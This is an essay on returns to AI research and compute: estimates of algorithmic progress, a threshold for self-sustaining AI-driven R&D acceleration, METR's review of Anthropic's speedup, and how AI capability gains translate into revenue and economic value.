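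Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because some cover the whole process, including gains from post-training. The main difficulty is that nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much capability the extra compute should have added and credit the rest to better algorithms, so any error in that estimate also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues got a gain of about 4-fold a year when they estimated the effect of compute from the LLaMA 2 models, and 20-fold when they used LLaMA 3.1.

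The remainder also includes the effects of anything else that improved. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered text and expensive post-training examples. If he is right, a developer that stopped buying data would lose much of what looks like a return to ideas.

Another problem is that many better methods help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing until compute grows too. If real methods behave at all like this, research can't fully replace bigger training runs. The bias toward large models may partly reflect developers' choices, though, because they have been building larger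 models every year and had little reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

### Dividing by research effort

Research effort in AI includes experiments and AI agents as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues combine them by weighting each input's growth rate by its share of research spending. They measure growth in natural logarithms, so an input that triples in a year grows at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

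Their calibration uses threefold growth for both staff and experimental compute, so the weights don't matter. Efficiency also grew threefold in the 2024 estimate, which gives:

return to research = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

The table shows how the return changes with the estimate of efficiency growth, if effort still triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Return to research |
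|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times | 21 months | 0.4 |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Pre-training (2024 study) | 3 times | 8 months | 1.0 |
| Whole process (2025) | 3.5 times | 7 months | 1.1 |
| Whole process, from benchmark scores | 6 times | 5 months | 1.6 |
| Whole process (2026) | 10 times | 4 months | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is just as uncertain. If effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the return would fall from 1 to 0.7. The calibration also leaves out the compute that AI agents use for research, which was small until recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents accounted for 5% of research spending and their compute grew 100-fold in a year, total effort would grow about 3.6-fold and the return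 would be 0.86.

The formula also assumes steady growth. The gains from research arrive over several years, so if a developer suddenly increases its effort, the ratio at first understates the return. Dividing 2024 efficiency growth by 2026 effort growth would be meaningless, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave out the recent surge in agents.

With a return of 1, efficiency grows linearly with research effort. Better methods act like extra compute, so each doubling of efficiency adds a fixed number of points on the ECI. Returns to research effort on the index would therefore be logarithmic, at about 4.5 points per doubling of effort.

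### Separating research from compute

By the pooled estimate, the index rises 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in compute. At that rate, training compute growing 4.5-fold a year would contribute roughly 6.5 × ln 4.5, or 9.8 points, and efficiency growing threefold a year would contribute roughly 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1. The total is about 17 points a year, but the index has risen by only 14.

| Points per e-fold | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Points from compute | Points from research | Total per year |
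|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 4.5 times | 3 times | 9.8 | 7.1 | 16.9 |
| 6.5 | 3 times | 3 times | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| 6.5 | 4.5 times | 10 times | 9.8 | 15.0 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 4.5 times | 3 times | 6.0 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 4.5 times | 6 times | 6.0 | 7.2 | 13.2 |

The mismatch most likely arises because the 6.5 slope already includes some of the benefit of better methods, so adding efficiency counts that part twice. A slope of 5.4 would make the total exactly 14. Slower growth in compute would also close the gap, as the second row shows, and there are too few recent figures to rule it out.

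The last two rows use the slope from the LLaMA families, about 4 points. The final row comes close to 14. Ho and colleagues calculated the sixfold gain by subtracting the contribution of compute from a trend of about 13 points a year, so the final row had to come close to that trend and doesn't independently confirm it.

Tenfold growth in efficiency doesn't fit the 6.5 slope, because research alone would then add more points than the index gained. Without that row, research accounts for 42% to 54% of the total, or roughly half.

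The same calculation overestimates the rise by even more for the years before the 2024 acceleration, when the index rose only about 8 points a year. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time probably explain much of the acceleration, but they are hard to include in a calculation that uses one slope for all compute.

### When AI does the research

So far, developers have bought research effort. If better models also do research, a gain in capability increases the effort behind the next gain. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin F. Jones, 2025) sets out the limits on this effect. The 1995 model is by a different Jones.

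Jones treats research as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. In the short run, making the machines 1% better speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending, so a 20% share gives a 0.2% gain. The gain also shrinks as the machines improve, because the tasks they can't do become the bottleneck. Suppose AI does half of all tasks perfectly and at no cost. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, the pace of progress doubles under Jones's formula, however intelligent the AI becomes. With a milder bottleneck, where his parameter θ is −1, it quadruples.

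Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far, so the increase may mean that engineers write more code for each useful result. He notes that some METR colleagues disagree with his analysis.

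#### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep speeding up progress by itself, with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per e-fold of efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1 and the last term at 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model one index point better must make the company's whole research effort at least about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on these assumptions the condition would hold if switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research productivity by at least that much.

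To see why 15% is the dividing line, suppose a discovery raises efficiency by 1%. The index rises by 0.065 points, research effort rises by about 1%, and efficiency eventually rises by another 1%, so each round is as large as the last. If a point raised research effort by only 9%, the second round would add 0.59% and the third 0.34%, and the total would settle at about 2.4%. Feedback below the threshold therefore speeds up progress but can't sustain the acceleration.

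Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a log gain of ln 4 ÷ 16, or 0.087, per point.

#### How firm are the two numbers?

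The threshold depends less on the disputed estimates than it seems to. Multiplying the first and last terms of the condition gives the index points that better algorithms add in a year, divided by the growth rate of effort, which is 7.1 ÷ 1.1 with the figures above. Ho and colleagues used a lower slope and a higher rate of efficiency growth, but they estimated that algorithms alone add 0.30 units a year, which converts to roughly the same number of index points, so the two approaches give nearly the same threshold.

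However, Ho and colleagues' estimate is very uncertain, and its range implies a threshold between 9% and 46%. The low end matches the estimated actual figure. The calculation also assumes that efficiency and compute are interchangeable. If better methods need bigger training runs, feedback without more compute would be weaker than the condition implies.

The 9% gain per point is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overstated their gains. In a METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over 16 points. Researchers' work is also only one input to research. If their pay is about a third of the cost, as in one estimate for model development, then making them four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per point.

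An average can hide a rising trend, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the figure would have been 15%, at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing, and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The 16 points are also counted up to Opus 4.8, while the fourfold gain comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

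Even if the condition held for a while, progress might not keep accelerating. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even reducing that process's compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow acceleration, confined to work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, programming and much of mathematics. In that case, mathematics could keep advancing quickly while returns elsewhere stayed ordinary.

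Other feedback could strengthen the loop. Better models earn more revenue, which buys more compute and data, and AI can also make models run more efficiently. The efficiency effect looked weak in METR's NanoGPT test, where agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is changing the return to research comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

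According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says its staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including training compute, headcount, spending on agents and the history of algorithmic efficiency. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

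#### How METR measured the acceleration

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate includes three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7.

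The result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

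Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations from METR. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Indices of this kind can also show an acceleration that didn't happen. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's case is stronger than such a detection by itself, because METR compared fixed periods and had a year of later data. But the index alone wouldn't justify much confidence in a doubling.

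#### How much was due to AI?

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so something else must have caused the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but say that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff said they mainly use AI as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

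Surveys give much higher figures. Staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these figures as very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly in informal polls and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

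The 1.9 gives a rough estimate of how much algorithmic progress has sped up. Suppose compute supplied half of the old growth and has kept adding the same number of points each year. Algorithmic progress, the other half, must then have added points 2.8 times as fast as before, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 is 1.9. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, it would now be rising about 20-fold a year. Research effort would also have had to grow about 20-fold a year for the return to research to have stayed at 1. Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew much faster than that, and its staff much more slowly. Nobody outside the company knows how much each counts towards research effort, so the acceleration could reflect a higher return to research, much more research, or both.

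METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its staff say they aren't confident in this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which findings depended on redacted material. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

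Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that revealing what drives the speedup would show others how to achieve it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and McCandlish acknowledges that the information is commercially sensitive.

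METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

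### The data that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues list figures they think AI companies could measure and safely publish. The table gives the most useful ones for calculating returns.

| Data requested from companies | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training | How fast efficiency has grown, and whether the 6.5-point slope still holds |
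| Efficiency gains measured at several model sizes | Whether better methods can replace compute or only help large training runs |
| Staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers | How fast the human part of research effort is growing |
| Spending on experiments, by domain and over time | How far a shortage of experimental compute limits research |
| Spending on AI agents for research, by domain and over time | How much the surge in agents lowers the calculated return |
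| Total research spending, with a matching price index | The growth of research effort, without having to estimate each input |
| Spending on training data | How much of the apparent algorithmic progress developers really bought as data |
| Results of giving teams random amounts of labour and compute | Whether researchers and experiments can replace each other |
| Randomised trials of research with weaker and stronger models | The gain in research productivity per index point, which the 9% figure only guesses at |
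| The share of technical advances that AI produced | Whether AI is replacing researchers or only assisting them |

The trials would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would raise the same doubts as the productivity surveys.

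Two of the items are requests for data on spending by domain. If these data were published over several years, they would give the first real measure of how much experimental and agent compute goes into mathematics, although shared costs such as pre-training would still have to be divided among domains.

METR saw several of these figures, so Anthropic already has them. McCandlish said in November that the company planned to publish, within weeks, its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

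## Do diminishing capability gains mean diminishing economic value?

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman claims that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, so he expects investment to keep growing exponentially even though capability grows only logarithmically with spending. If he is right, returns could diminish steeply on a capability index while staying constant or even rising in money.

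### The algebra

Let S be spending, C capability and V value. Suppose each doubling of spending adds d points of capability, and every h points of capability double the value:

C = c + d × log₂(S)

V = v × 2^(C ÷ h)

Here c and v are constants. Substituting the formula for C into the formula for V gives:

V = constant × S^(d ÷ h)

If capability grows logarithmically with spending and value grows exponentially with capability, then value follows a power law in spending. The returns depend on d, the capability gained from each doubling of spending, and h, the capability needed to double the value. Returns in value are linear if d equals h, sublinear if d is less than h, and superlinear if d is greater than h.

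In *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, the blogger "just a tourist" uses a version of this argument in which value is proportional to compute, and admits that it is a toy equation that omits the constants. But those constants determine whether value has diminishing returns to compute, and omitting them sets the exponent to 1 without evidence.

Altman's claim that value is "super-exponential" is stronger than he needs. It means that h, the number of points over which value doubles, shrinks as models improve. If doubling compute adds 4.5 points, as in the pooled estimate for the ECI, the exponent relating value to compute would rise from 0.9 when value doubles every 5 points to 1.5 when it doubles every 3.

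Investment can also make sense without linear returns. Suppose a developer that spends S million dollars earns 40 × √S million. Spending $100 million brings in $400 million, and spending $400 million brings in $800 million. Raising spending to $800 million would bring in only about $330 million more for the extra $400 million. The best budget is $400 million, because each dollar beyond that brings in less than a dollar. Sublinear economic returns limit how much it makes sense to spend, but that limit may be far above what anyone spends today.

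### Testing the claim with revenue

Nobody measures the value of AI directly, so analysts usually look at what customers pay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

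The table compares that growth with the ECI. Its last column takes the index's gain per doubling of training compute, 4.5 points, and divides it by the number of points that went with each doubling of revenue.

| Year | Growth in combined revenue (yearly pace) | Rise in the index (points a year) | Points per doubling of revenue (h) | Implied exponent (d ÷ h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 times | About 13 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
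| 2025 | 4.7 times | 14 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 2026, to August | 7.5 times | 14 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

Revenue grew faster than exponentially with the index, as Altman's claim requires, and by 2026 the return to compute was close to linear. But the pattern is fragile. The two companies' combined revenue grew by just under 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. If the index rose at its usual pace, revenue was again doubling about every 6 index points.

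A bigger problem is that revenue can grow while capability stands still, because customers take years to adopt a new technology. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving. If half of the revenue doublings in 2026 came from this delayed adoption, the exponent would be about 0.5 instead of 0.9. They don't estimate how much came from it, so the data fit both linear and clearly sublinear returns.

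The economic value of AI also can't keep growing quickly forever. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, but it means that either growth slows or AI transforms the economy within that time.

### Thresholds

Value may grow faster than capability, partly because a model's work on many tasks is useful only if it is good enough. Proofs are an extreme case, since a proof with one false step doesn't establish its theorem. As just a tourist points out, a person still has to find the mistake when an assistant gets almost every detail right.

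Suppose a complete 50-step proof is worth $10,000 and an expert charges $3,000 to check it. If errors are independent, the model's reliability on each step determines whether the model is worth using.

| Steps the model gets right | Chance that the whole proof is correct | Expected value after paying the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 22% | −$800 |
| 98% | 36% | $600 |
| 99.9% | 95% | $6,500 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 97% to 98% turns a loss into a profit, and raising it to 99.9% multiplies the profit by about ten. These gains would look tiny on a test of single steps. The accuracy needed to make a profit depends on the cost of checking, so this threshold almost disappears when a program such as Lean checks the proof for a few dollars. Even the weakest of the three models is then worth running, because its failures cost little.

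Mathematics also has results between success and failure. OpenAI repaired most of the faulty proofs in its October release, so gaps in a proof can often be fixed. A complete proof of a weaker statement can also be valuable, as OpenAI's theorem on the zeta function was.

The companies' revenue also jumps when models pass a threshold, according to You and Bye. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, when its models were a niche product. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised that to $1 billion a year in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have passed a similar point with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, the surge of 2026 could fade until models pass the next threshold, perhaps by handling large projects or automating office work outside programming.

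Value grows exponentially if every further h points unlock as much value as all earlier progress combined. Whether that happens depends on how many thresholds lie ahead and how much each is worth, and nothing guarantees it. Timing matters too. Chips lose value quickly and lenders charge interest, so just a tourist argues that developers have to reach a threshold within the working life of the hardware they bought to get there.

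### Tasks that models already do well enough

For other tasks, more capability adds almost no economic value. Suppose a company processes 100,000 invoices a year and each mistake costs $20 to fix. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% saves $90,000 a year. Cutting it to 0.05% saves another $9,000, and a perfect model would save only $1,000 more.

Developers already sell separate products for such work. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for invoice processing and data entry priced 50% below two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Companies that need a model to process invoices have no reason to pay more for one that can also prove theorems.

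Cheaper models eventually catch up on any measure that has a maximum. Fogelson and colleagues point out that outspending rivals therefore protects a business in the long run only where customers value performance that has no maximum.

Markets that reward rank are an exception, as when a contract goes to whichever model scores highest. In such markets, a developer can profit from a very small lead, even on a task where every model is nearly perfect. Much of that profit comes at a rival's expense, so it may justify one company's spending without adding much value overall.

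### Revenue against compute spending

Anthropic is the only leading developer that publishes both its revenue and its compute costs. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The table compares revenue with compute and infrastructure spending. Most of the quarterly compute figures are approximate because they come from subtracting totals in several reports on the filing, including Tom's Hardware and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

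| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.40 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.8 | $1.73 |

Revenue returns to compute spending have been strongly superlinear. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew twelvefold and compute spending nearly fivefold, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 1.6. For the first half of the year the exponent was about 2, or about 1.7 counting only the compute that didn't serve customers.

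The result reverses in the most recent quarter. Compute spending rose by about 77% between the second and third quarters, but revenue rose by only 47%, for an exponent of about 0.7. Each additional dollar of compute came with a little under $1.30 of additional revenue, much less than the second quarter's average of $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute.

That drop probably exaggerates the decline, because Anthropic bought a lot of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter and so paid more for the same number of operations. A single quarter is also a poor guide when research spending pays off later. But the yearly figures err in the other direction. Anthropic overtook OpenAI that year, and some of its growth came from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor.

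OpenAI's latest quarter was better on this measure. Its revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion, while its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Adding revenue to the loss shows that total costs rose by roughly 25%, from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Revenue grew about twice as fast as costs, but OpenAI still spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned. These costs leave out some items and include salaries and marketing, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's compute figures.

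Growing returns have not yet produced steady profits. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and without them the company would have made about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted margin, which also excludes stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

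Future costs are much larger. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by half to match the cost of those five deals. Revenue has grown by that much in a single quarter, but the company has to make most of these payments even if growth stops.

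### Why revenue is an imperfect measure

A price cut can lower revenue even when customers benefit more. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. Anthropic said in September that Opus 5.5 did the same tasks for about 40% less than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. If customers bought no more tasks than before, such a cut would lower revenue even though the work stayed the same.

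Competition forces many of these price cuts. Jin reports that OpenAI lowered the prices of its latest models to win business customers. The more closely rivals match each other, the more of the value goes to users, so developers' revenue could show diminishing returns even as the benefit to society keeps rising.

Revenue also leaves out most of what free users gain. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The other 91.5% may see advertisements, but what advertisers pay depends little on how useful the answers were.

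The timing of costs and sales is another difficulty. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in compute. Lenders provided much of the money before its revenue surged in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. Dividing this year's revenue by this year's spending therefore compares sales of existing models partly with the cost of future ones. Dividing revenue in the first half of 2026 by compute spending a year earlier gives about $7 per dollar instead of $1.82. Neither ratio is right, because some compute earns money immediately and some takes a year or more.

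Even the revenue figures are less reliable than they look. You and Bye explain that when customers buy models through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. An analyst using the earlier figure would have overestimated OpenAI's returns by 40%.

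### Diminishing economic returns as a brake on progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists diminishing economic returns among the bottlenecks that could slow AI. It puts the compute cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If these investments don't produce enough revenue, companies may cut them sharply. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

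*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that how much finance limits progress depends on where the progress comes from. If developers rely mainly on more compute, finance could become a major bottleneck. If most progress comes from better algorithms or AI systems that improve themselves, costs can rise much more slowly than capability, and finance would be a minor obstacle.

The report's evidence of weak returns was that consumers' trust in AI was low on average and that many companies were struggling to adopt it. It came out in February 2026, before most of the year's revenue growth. Since then, Anthropic has reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier, including those who have left, now spend about nine times as much in total. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) also reports that more than 11,900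 customers spent at least $100,000 in twelve months, up from about 950.

The ninefold increase in businesses' spending on AI is good evidence that they expect a benefit, but weak evidence that they have received one. Some companies may be buying because their competitors are, or may still be experimenting, and they could cut back if their own profits don't improve.

### What a theorem is worth

None of this revenue comes from selling theorems. Mathematicians publish their results for anyone to use, so a theorem has almost no market price. The remaining ways to value one are by its practical use, its significance to other mathematicians, and the human effort that the AI replaced.

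The usefulness of a mathematical result is easiest to estimate in dollars when the result makes a calculation cheaper. AlphaEvolve's faster method for one operation cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. That saves about $5 million on a $500 million training run and can save a similar amount on each later run. Very few theorems have such a direct use, and others become useful only decades later, so this approach undervalues most new mathematics.

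Prizes come closest to putting a price on mathematical significance, but they are a rough measure. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven problems, regardless of importance, and intended the prizes as recognition, not as estimates of value. OpenAI reportedly spent millions on compute for Navier–Stokes, so it lost money if the prize is the only return counted, but the publicity may have been worth more to it than the prize.

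In Epoch AI's official run on Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each, including all the failed attempts. That would pay a skilled person for 67 hours at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, which probably takes a mathematician months. Three months of full-time work would cost about $72,000 at the same rate, so the model's solutions look much cheaper than human work. Epoch AI got further solutions by repeating attempts, but these cost over $90,000 each, or about 600 hours of human time, and were roughly break-even at best.

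This approach gives a dull result the same value as a deep one that took equally long. It also assumes that somebody would have paid for the work.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis scores very differently on each approach. It has no immediate commercial use, but few results in mathematics are as significant. The human effort it replaced could range from months to decades, depending on whether Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft proof is correct.
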